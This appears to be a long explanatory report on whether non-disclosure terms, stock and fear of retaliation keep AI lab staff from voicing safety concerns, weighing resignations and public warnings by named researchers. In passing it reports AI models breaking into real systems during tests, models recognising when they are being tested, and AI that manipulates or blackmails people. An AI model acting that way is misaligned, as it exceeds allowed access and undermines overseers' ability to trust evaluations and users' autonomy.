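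OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A company that fears leaks understandably wants to know who is talking about what. But under these terms, employees cannot warn the assessors without their managers finding out. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

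### Studies of NDAs in other industries

The best evidence on how much contracts and fear of retaliation suppress speech comes from ordinary workplaces. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied workers' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. Beginning in 2019, three US states stopped companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. The researchers estimate that these laws lowered companies' average ratings by about 5%, or a little under a fifth of a star for a company rated 3.5 out of five.

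Workers in those states also wrote more negative content and made more complaints to federal agencies. They became less likely to hide parts of their identity when they posted something negative, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. Sockin and colleagues published a version of the work in PNAS in 2026.

The effect looks small, but it is an average over everyone who posts a review, and most of them probably had nothing serious to disclose. Those who did may have changed their behaviour much more. As Sockin and colleagues explain, the laws strengthened protection against retaliation as well as narrowing NDAs. If the protection caused most of the effect, a lab that only deletes its non-disparagement clause should expect little new criticism.

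Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, looked at press coverage after state laws weakened NDAs about misconduct. Affected companies got more coverage than comparable ones, the coverage was more negative, and share prices reacted more strongly to the articles. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. Frontier labs are highly visible in the media, but most employ far fewer people than a large retailer or bank.

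Both studies concern misconduct, while many lab staff worry about lawful risks. Lab staff have much more money at stake than a typical Glassdoor reviewer, which should make them more cautious, but they can also find another well-paid job more easily. The effect probably has the same direction among lab staff, but the 5% figure does not apply to them.

### Stock options and whistleblowing

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary employees more stock options. They used 784 shareholder class actions, according to Posner (2016), and compared the accused companies with others and with their own grants in years without violations. Companies granted 14% more options while they were allegedly misreporting than companies that were not accused, Fortune (2017) reported. Among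 the accused, companies that no insider reported had granted 78% more options than those that a whistleblower exposed (2.44% of the company against 1.37%).

In a published reply to the study, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Companies did not grant the options at random. A fast-growing company with a soaring share price might grant more options, feel more pressure to inflate its results, and have employees who are too happy to look closely, without anyone trying to buy silence.

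Equity could also encourage people to report problems. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that employees who own stock should want to report fraud early, because shareholders do better in the long run if someone stops it before it grows. At a lab, the same reasoning gives employees who own stock a motive to get a danger fixed quietly, but much less reason to tell a newspaper.

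Labs grant equity to compete for researchers, but it could still discourage criticism. The strength of that effect depends on the type of equity. If Anthropic's shares fell 10% from their listing price of $83, its average employee option would lose about 10% of its value, but an option with an exercise price of $75 would lose its entire gain. Exposing a fraud is also far more likely to cause a sharp fall in a share price than warning about a future model, so the 78% gap is probably a poor guide to the size of any effect at a lab.

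### What happened to people who exposed fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19% of them, more than industry regulators (16%) or the media (14%). Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), quoting the study, reports that 82% of the cases where the employee could be identified involved a claim that the whistleblower had been fired, had quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

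That alarming figure rests on at most roughly 40 cases, and on what the whistleblowers themselves alleged. It leaves out people who reported anonymously and kept their jobs. Some of the whistleblowers it counts might have lost their jobs anyway, since a company caught in a large fraud often shrinks or collapses. Most of the period studied was also before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave such employees legal protection.

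A more important difference between the study's sample and lab staff is that the sample contains only frauds that came to light, so the employees who reported them had been right and could eventually point to the outcome. A researcher who warns that a model has a 5% chance of escaping control will most likely see nothing happen, even if the estimate was correct, and colleagues may remember the warning as a false alarm. The researcher can't expect a reward either. Dyck and colleagues found that offering whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers helped to bring out frauds against it without increasing frivolous suits. Nobody recovers any money when a lab decides not to train a dangerous model, so a similar scheme for AI would need another source of money.

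## What researchers have said about risk after leaving, and whether it differs from what they said before

If unvested stock and fear of dismissal kept employees from saying how worried they were, their public statements should sound more alarmed after they leave. But people who sound more alarmed after resigning may now feel free to voice a fear they already had, or they may have become more afraid and resigned because of it.

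Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 shows how hard it is to tell whether researchers speak differently after leaving because they are freer to speak or because they have changed their minds. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that he left so that he could speak freely about risk. But Hinton also said at the time that he used to think general AI was decades away and no longer did. Because he changed his mind and left his job at about the same time, his alarm in 2023 reveals little about what he had held back at Google.

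### Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo

In July 2023, while still at OpenAI, Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote on its website that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet knew how to steer it. Their post announced a new team to work on controlling superintelligence, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. He also wrote that building machines smarter than people was inherently dangerous. OpenAI had published much the same thing ten months earlier, so what was new was his claim that the company was neglecting the danger.

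Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do, so they did not disagree much about the facts. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, which gave him some interest in making OpenAI look careless and also suggests he did not object to building frontier models as such.

Kokotajlo began writing about AI takeover on a public forum before he joined OpenAI. In November 2023, while he worked there, he published a debate with two other forecasters on when AI would be able to do nearly all the jobs that people can do remotely. His median estimate was about four years, while theirs were 13 and 40. After leaving, he told The New York Times in June 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

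The figure would have surprised few regular readers of the forum. Resigning brought Kokotajlo's views to a much larger audience without obviously changing them.

Kokotajlo did give the newspaper new information about his former employer, saying that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first disputed this and later confirmed it. Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement so that he could criticise the company. A serving employee who published this information would very likely have lost their job.

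### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that the peril came from several connected crises as well as from AI and biological weapons. He also described pressure inside the company to set aside what matters most, but gave no example.

Only weeks earlier, his team had published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for exchanges in which it might weaken people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. An outsider would learn more about Sharma's worries about AI from this study, which he published as an employee, than from his resignation letter.

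Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week with a New York Times essay about advertising in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. *Time To Resign?*, from AI for the rest of us, quotes her calling these conversations "an archive of human candour that has no precedent". She argued that advertising built on this archive could manipulate users.

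While at OpenAI, Hitzig co-wrote a 2025 study of what people use ChatGPT for, so she knew the subject well. But she could not have published this criticism much earlier, because OpenAI had only just begun to introduce advertisements, which Altman had once called a last resort. This change in OpenAI's plans probably explains her essay better than any new freedom to speak.

Hieu Pham, who was then an OpenAI employee and was not leaving, made the bluntest statement about extinction that week. He wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing," according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The word "finally" suggests that he had recently changed his mind. Axios added that most people at these companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without great harm.

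### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for putting safety first, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. A week before he resigned, he had arranged to switch from training models to safety research.

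An Anthropic researcher announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*).

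Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg points out that attention can build on itself whether or not a claim is true, so Coxon's larger audience does not make him more credible than Leike or Sharma. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon asked AI safety groups to spread the post, but thinks he acted in good faith.

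Before he quit Anthropic, Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The fullest profile of him, Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, draws on people who knew him. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher" with the typical concerns of people who know the technology well. A friend once tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining because it could be dangerous, but he continued.

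Coxon says he had worried privately for years. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, at school. But he told the profile's reporters he had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow development if necessary.

On this account, he had an old worry and a reassuring assumption, and he lost the assumption as models improved faster than he expected and became harder to monitor. That would mean he did not spend three years hiding a belief that the labs were gambling with people's lives. People often tidy up their own histories after a big decision, but his friends' descriptions fit this version.

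Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and by his account staff must stay six months before any stock vests. He told Axios' *Scoop* that none of his equity had vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He didn't say how much he gave up. Someone with a $4 million grant that vested evenly over four years would have received $500,000 at six months, so leaving two months early would have cost them $250,000 for each month they did not work. Coxon's first stock would have vested in early November, the month Anthropic listed its shares.

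Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest, but he criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic and may have lowered the value of his own shares. OpenAI is not known to have threatened his equity, which is further evidence that it has kept its 2024 promise. This is better evidence than Andrew Ho's post about share prices, because Coxon was criticising OpenAI over safety.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

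These remarks are hard to reconcile with his original post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly. He seems to have meant that taking part in the race is irresponsible, however careful a company is. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gives a similar interpretation, in which he thought the labs' safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

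Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower", which both supporters and critics have given him, saying he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss among themselves. The most alarming internal facts to emerge that week came from Anthropic, which on 9 September published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, including one it had not previously disclosed.

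Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people "express fear privately". This is the most direct claim by any recent leaver that private and public views differ. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes the passage in full.

He named nobody, and Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all* notes that no one can independently verify what he heard. Axios offers some support. Its reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside the two companies and found them increasingly frightened. But people who talk to reporters about their fears are probably more frightened than their colleagues, and Axios did not compare what any one person said in private with what they said on the record.

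Coxon's claim is also about tone. Suppose an executive calmly tells an interviewer that there is a 25% chance of disaster, then gives the same number at dinner, visibly shaken. Coxon would be right that the executive sounds calmer in the press. Listeners may still be misled, because most people judge how serious a danger is partly from how the speaker sounds.

### The serving staff who agreed with him

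Evan Hubinger gave his estimate, above 10% within the next decade, in a reply in which he called Coxon correct. The Next Web stresses that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. His concern about alignment was not new either, since he had argued in a November 2025 post that it remained a hard, unsolved problem.

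Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise win the race. He also wrote that researchers can nudge models towards better behaviour but have no method that reliably aligns them. He described the plan, as far as there is one, as making AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

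Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually hold the most equity, so if he is right, money does not stop people from worrying, though it might still affect what they say. He offered no figures, and he knows Anthropic best. Its founders left OpenAI to build a safer lab, so the pattern may not hold at Meta or xAI.

Senior researchers could also be more concerned for reasons other than having seen more evidence. Lambert observes in Interconnects that many of them were among the earliest to bet on AI's rapid progress and have been right repeatedly. That record could make them overconfident in their predictions, including predictions of catastrophe.

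Zeteo, a news site, listed nine AI researchers who raised the alarm within about 72 hours, six of whom were then working at a frontier lab. One of them, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal. Andreas Kirsch, who later published Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism, wondered in his post whether it would get him into more trouble.

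Zeteo asked why they had all taken so long to speak, though some had spoken earlier, as Hubinger's post shows. Others may have found it easier once a well-regarded colleague had gone first. The replies agreeing with Coxon are weak evidence of what his other colleagues thought, because those who disagreed had less reason to start a public argument with him. Neither Alberto nor Lambert had a count, but Alberto thinks most people inside the labs share Coxon's view. Lambert thinks a substantial group does, but is not sure it is a majority.

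### Whether leavers were more worried than they had let on

Company heads had talked about extinction for years before these resignations. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei counted losing control of powerful AI among the main dangers.

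The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Amodei had stood out in the industry for wanting mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky, and favoured both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules, according to Nolan. Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

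Researchers who left do not consistently give higher estimates than those still at the labs. Kokotajlo's 70% is far above Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but Williams gave 70% while still employed at OpenAI. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is close to Hinton's 10% to 20%. Leike and Kokotajlo both wrote openly about catastrophe while at OpenAI, and neither is on record as sounding relaxed about it there.

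The leavers and their supporters at the labs were sometimes more specific about dates. Neither Amodei's 25% nor the 2023 statement came with a deadline. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, Hubinger about the next ten years and Marks about the next few. A warning that AI might cause extinction by 2030 is harder for an official to leave to a successor than one with no date. If executives expect the danger within a few years but leave the date out, the public may underestimate how worried they are, even if the executives state the probability honestly.

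The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are little help in comparing what researchers said before and after leaving. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that warnings fill 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages and include one about an existential threat. But companies use those pages for every kind of business risk, and Mowshowitz found that the existential threat got only a brief mention.

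The comparison covers only people who had stated their views publicly before they left. Coxon had not, and neither have most lab staff. He said nothing publicly about his worries until September 2026. His is only one case, but it shows that a researcher can stay publicly silent for three years while privately concerned, without a non-disparagement clause being the obvious reason.

Sceptics mainly question how much any of these people know. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes the risk of AI-caused disasters seriously. He thinks working at the labs, especially Anthropic, distorts people's judgement. They could still be sincere, and the distortion would explain why former and current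 staff give similar answers, since they formed their views in the same place.

### Whether they ranked the dangers differently

Researchers who left differed on what worried them most. Alex Turner worked on alignment at Google DeepMind for more than two years and resigned in July 2026 over Google's Pentagon deal, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said afterwards that he had written in an internal memo that the company's defences against theft by foreign spies were badly inadequate. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

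| Main concern | Who raised it on leaving | What they had said or done before | What company heads had said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Kokotajlo, Coxon | Kokotajlo wrote about AI takeover on a public forum. Coxon had said nothing publicly. | They had warned of it since at least 2015. |
| Racing | Coxon | Nothing public | Pachocki had called a race towards self-improving AI risky. |
| Security and neglected safety work | Leike, Aschenbrenner | Leike argued with OpenAI's leaders, and Aschenbrenner wrote his memo, both in private. | OpenAI had promised its safety team a fifth of its computing power. |
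| Advertising | Hitzig | She co-wrote a study of how people use ChatGPT. | Altman had called advertising a last resort. |
| Military use | Turner, Liguori, Kirsch | Turner petitioned his managers, and Liguori helped organise a demonstration. | Google says it opposes autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and domestic mass surveillance. |
| Several crises at once | Sharma | He published research on chatbots that weaken people's judgement. | Amodei had described a range of AI dangers, but not the same wider crises. |

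Extinction was the main concern of only two of the nine people in the table, whereas executives talk about it often and about advertising or military contracts much less. Turner and Liguori, at least, did not keep their different priorities private. NDTV reports that Turner rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal before he gave up.

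The reason someone gives for resigning is also a poor guide to which danger they think is worst. Turner resigned over military use, yet in his NDTV interview he talked mostly about AI agents going rogue and said both OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down. Marks fears extinction and stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make it less likely. Someone with his views might well stay to work on the danger they fear most but resign over a smaller matter they can't accept being part of, such as a weapons contract.

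Aschenbrenner's memo is the best evidence of a hidden priority, because he put a concern in writing inside the company before he raised it in public. Although he and Coxon had both worked at OpenAI, their conclusions were nearly opposite. In the essays he published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and protect its models from theft. Coxon thought that fear of China was sometimes excessive and helped the labs justify pushing ahead.

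### What leavers revealed about their employers

The clearest difference is that people spoke more candidly about their own company's behavior after leaving. OpenAI's safety researchers had discussed extinction openly while employed there, but Leike complained publicly about the shortage of computing power only after he resigned. Kokotajlo's information about the tests in India and Aschenbrenner's account of weak security also came out after they left. Hitzig's criticism of advertising is probably another example, although OpenAI itself had announced the plan she criticized.

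Those examples all come from OpenAI, and three of the four date from the spring and summer of 2024. Relations between its leaders and some of its safety staff were especially bad then, after the board briefly removed Altman as chief executive the previous November. Sharma and Coxon left Anthropic, and neither disclosed anything specific about its conduct. Coxon says this is because he had not seen the company cut corners on safety. But he was there for four months, nearly all of it spent on pretraining, so he may have had little chance to see how its leaders decided whether a model was safe to release.

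A wish to stay on good terms with former colleagues might also explain the difference. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, went to METR, which depends on labs for access to their models. He wrote that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". He also called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. In these remarks he spoke strongly about the industry but revealed nothing about what Anthropic did while he worked there.

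Current employees can evidently criticise their employer in general terms. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, and Tomek Korbak wrote while at OpenAI that he was unhappy with much of what the company did. Their posts lacked the kind of detail that Leike and Kokotajlo gave, such as how much computing power a safety team got or which approval a company skipped. Ordinary confidentiality agreements would be enough to keep such details out of public posts, even if nobody feared for their job.

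Staff sometimes tell their managers these things, but the public learned from a newspaper of the two OpenAI employees' warning about monitoring, and only after the Hugging Face attack.

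## How much a warning, or silence, tells an outsider

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring had said nothing in public, so an outsider might have assumed they had no complaint. Contracts, money and loyalty keep some employees quiet, while conviction or ambition leads others to speak. To learn anything from a statement or a silence, an outsider has to consider how likely the person was to speak if they were worried, and how likely if they were not.

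### Silence with and without a non-disparagement clause

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose half of the people who leave a lab are seriously concerned about it. Without a non-disparagement clause, 40% of the concerned speak out, and so do 2% of the rest, perhaps because they have a grudge or enjoy attention. If they have all signed one, 5% of the concerned speak out and none of the rest do.

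| Per 1,000 leavers (assumed numbers) | No clause | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, and speak out | 200 | 25 |
| Concerned, and stay silent | 300 | 475 |
| Not concerned, and speak out | 10 | 0 |
| Not concerned, and stay silent | 490 | 500 |
| Chance that a silent leaver is concerned | 38% | 49% |
| Chance that a leaver who speaks out is concerned | 95% | 100% |

Without a clause, 790 leavers stay silent and 300 of them are concerned, so a leaver's silence lowers the probability that they are concerned from 50% to 38%. With a clause, 475 of the 975 silent leavers are concerned, so silence lowers the probability only to 49% and is almost useless as evidence. Warnings are strong evidence of concern either way, but the clause prevents seven out of eight of them.

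Outsiders make the largest error when they don't know that the clause exists. If 25 of 1,000 leavers speak, outsiders who assume the rates that apply without a clause would expect 20 speakers even if nobody was concerned. They would conclude that only about 1% of leavers are concerned, when the true figure in this example is 50%. OpenAI's exit papers, which required people to keep the terms secret, put the public in roughly this position until May 2024.

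The example depends heavily on the 40% figure. If only 10% of concerned people would speak up even without the clause, because of confidentiality and career worries, silence would lower the probability only to 48%, and deleting the clause would hardly help outsiders. Beth Barnes thought those other pressures did more than the clause to hold back criticism of labs, which suggests the true rate is well below 40%, though nobody has measured it.

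### Non-disparagement canaries

At the end of May 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, proposed a way for outsiders to tell whose silence was informative. Former staff who were not bound by a non-disparagement clause would say so publicly, and the compilers would record it in a spreadsheet. If Bob and Joe say they are free and Alice says nothing, people can suspect that she is still bound, without her having to break a promise to keep the agreement secret.

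The LessWrong proposal takes its name from warrant canaries, which are public statements by some companies that they have never received a secret government order for customer data. A company takes its statement down if it receives one. It has to publish the statement before any order arrives, whereas the LessWrong proposal needs only enough people who are free to talk now.

The compilers were most worried about former OpenAI staff who had moved into testing AI models or advising governments, because they might be judging a company they had promised never to criticise. Jacob Hilton replied that people in such jobs usually avoid attacking companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan. He later accepted that he had overstated this. A tester who usually avoids criticising companies for other reasons may still need to criticise one harshly at some point.

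The proposal works only if most of those who are free take part. Suppose half of a lab's former staff are still bound. If 90% of the others declare that they are free, someone who has declared nothing is 91% likely to be bound. If only 5% declare it, the probability is 51%, barely more than the 50% an outsider started with. By early June 2024, seven people from a list of more than 500 had publicly said that they were not bound, so an outsider could infer almost nothing from the silence of the rest. Kelsey Piper's interviews later suggested that OpenAI had released most people.

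A lab could also write its contracts to defeat the idea. Warrant canaries depend on American law, which makes it much harder for the government to force people to lie than to forbid them to speak. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that private contracts may have no such limit, so a future agreement might require people to say they are free to speak. A court could refuse to enforce a promise to lie, but few former employees would want to be the test case.

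Canaries also show only whether someone has signed a clause. A person who truthfully says "I am not bound" may still hold unvested stock, or may know only things that are confidential. Canaries could still be useful at Google DeepMind now, because some staff there signed a lifetime ban on criticism and outsiders can't tell which staff did.

Barnes favoured a different scheme, which she credited to Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. A lab would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at some level of capability, and employees could publicly attach anonymous caveats or contradictions. If staff trusted the anonymity, an unchallenged statement would be real evidence that the lab was keeping its promise. They might not trust it, because the lab would presumably run the system. One mistaken or malicious employee could also discredit a true statement.

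### What giving up stock shows

A costly signal is an act that would make little sense for someone who did not mean it. Suppose someone has no worries about AI but could earn $200,000 in fees from a dramatic resignation. They may well resign if it is free, but they won't if it means forfeiting $500,000 of stock. An outsider who sees a person give up that much stock can therefore rule out that they are faking concern to earn fees of that size.

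The cost of giving a warning deters only people who expect a smaller reward for it. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that critics of AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. Someone who expects a $1 million book deal could forfeit $500,000 and still come out ahead.

Promising to give something up is weaker evidence than giving it up. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, suggested after Jacob Coxon's post that he and his colleagues would give up all their equity for better odds of human survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* asked whether they would still do so when the listing brought in billions. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade, so outsiders can't find out whether he would take it.

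It also matters what the person gave the stock up for. Daniel Kokotajlo believed he was giving up units he had already earned, in exchange only for the freedom to criticise OpenAI. Coxon lost his Anthropic stock because he left before any of it vested. A colleague who left after four months because he disliked the job would have lost his too. Coxon's loss does show he wasn't talking up Anthropic's shares to raise the value of his own, but Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his units is better evidence that he cared about being able to speak.

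Neither sacrifice is evidence that the danger is real. People have given away their savings because they expected the world to end on a particular date, and their sincerity did not make the prediction more likely to be true. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credited Coxon for giving up his shares but complained that his post contained no proof and no specific examples regulators could act on. She thought the post was more likely to cause anxiety than change.

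Her complaint is fair to readers, who need something to check, but a little unfair to Coxon. Confidentiality agreements forbid sharing the emails and screenshots she wanted, so outsiders should expect a vague warning from a worried researcher who keeps his promises. But a researcher with nothing specific to report would also write a vague warning. Forlini allowed that a vague post might make it easier for other researchers to speak up, because they would not feel they had to prove everything.

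Claims that outsiders can check do more to establish facts than an employee's decision to give up stock. Coxon told Axios that models now know when they are being tested, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outside testers can investigate that claim, but not the phrase "gambling with our lives". Kokotajlo's most useful checkable claim was his account of Microsoft's tests in India, because readers no longer had to rely on his character once Microsoft had confirmed it.

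Stock that a critic has kept is harder to interpret. A former Anthropic researcher who holds OpenAI shares might profit from attacking Anthropic, but he risks his own money if he attacks OpenAI, which makes him more believable. Coxon attacked both companies in the same post, and was harsher about OpenAI. He also wants political action to slow all the labs down, which would probably hurt OpenAI's value along with Anthropic's. On balance, his OpenAI stake probably makes his warning more credible, though many people saw it as hypocrisy.

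At Stanford on 9 November 2026, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon whether keeping his shares undermined his credibility, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money", said that he liked money, and conceded that he would have the moral high ground without them. A few days later he promised to donate their whole value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. He has not said how much the stake is worth.

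If Coxon keeps his promise, he will have much less personal interest in OpenAI's share price. Barnes made a similar but legally binding promise about her OpenAI units in 2021. Coxon's is not known to be binding, and he may not be able to sell until OpenAI's listing, planned for 2027.

Keeping the shares is weak evidence that Coxon doesn't believe what he says. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that wealth will be useless after superintelligence arrives, since people will either be dead or have everything they need. But someone who thinks the chance of extinction by 2030 is 10%, or even 50%, has good reason to want savings in case it doesn't happen.

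### Whether warnings are marketing

Coxon wrote in his resignation post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In its crude form, the accusation is that staff pretend to be afraid to make their company look powerful. People who have given up their stock in the company are unlikely to be doing this, and warnings would still be informative even if a fair number were pretence. In the assumed example, if 10% of the unconcerned leavers spoke out for gain, instead of 2%, a warning would still raise the probability that a leaver is concerned from 50% to 80%.

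Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product, "intentional or not". Investors are paying for the most valuable companies in history, so they want to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation.

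Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes a similar case using "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. The article does not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith, but it argues that fear of AI also justifies building it, because people who see themselves as conscientious conclude that they must do so before someone worse does. It also argues that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing.

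Forfeited stock does not rebut Serazio or Jacobin, because their claim is about the effect of warnings, not anyone's motive. That effect is hard to measure. Ten weeks after Coxon's post, Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion in the largest share sale ever, so the warnings evidently did not scare investors away. But some had expected $2 trillion before the listing, and the company's value fell to $1.3 trillion on the first day of trading. Nobody can tell from these figures what the company would have been worth if Coxon had left quietly.

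The political effects were bad for the labs. Big Technology argued that politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and pauses when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. It concluded that if the warnings were marketing, they would be "a massive failure". Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called for a boycott of both companies' consumer products.

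Tech companies' paid advertising is also evidence against the idea that fear sells. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. He also describes advertisements in which AI organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. He calls AI deeply unpopular and thinks companies must make it seem acceptable in ordinary life. If that is right, talk of extinction makes the advertisers' job harder, though it might still impress investors, who are not the audience for these commercials.

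People have cited Anthropic's listing documents on both sides of this question. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to almost 70,000 words, against about 15,600 in Meta's. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on listings, who noted that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Investors who lose money may sue over a danger the company left out, so the length probably reflects lawyers' caution more than a sales strategy.

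The filing's treatment of public fear is more useful evidence. It warns that if people think AI models manipulate them, the company could face regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and reputational damage even if no one is harmed, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the filing also lists Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk. Anthropic was therefore telling investors, in a document where false statements carry legal liability, that alarm about its products could cost it money. A list of risks would not mention any customers that alarm brought in, so this doesn't settle whether alarm hurts the company overall. The filing also acknowledges that people "within our organization" have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk, but doesn't say how many.

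Others suspect that labs want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. One reader of a post by the computer scientist Cal Newport objected that the cost of computing power already keeps small companies out. Another answered that a start-up can rent computing power more easily than it can build a specialised legal department. That motive might explain a company's support for licensing rules, but it doesn't explain Coxon's demands well, because a forced slowdown would mostly restrain the largest labs.

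Newport is a sceptic, but he does not think the warnings are marketing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guesses that many people at the labs hold something like a religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He thinks AI agents built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own, and that the labs could stop building the most hazardous ones with almost no loss of revenue. On his account, the staff are sincere but mistaken. Whether he is right depends on what AI can do, which nobody can determine by examining anyone's finances.

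The objection that warnings are marketing is strongest against general warnings about extinction, which imply that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and much weaker against criticism of a particular employer. Jan Leike's complaint that his safety team struggled to get computing power made OpenAI look careless, and it is hard to see how that would help sell its products. Current employees mostly give general warnings, so outsiders hear more warnings that might help a lab and less criticism that would embarrass it.

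### Who leaves, and who joins

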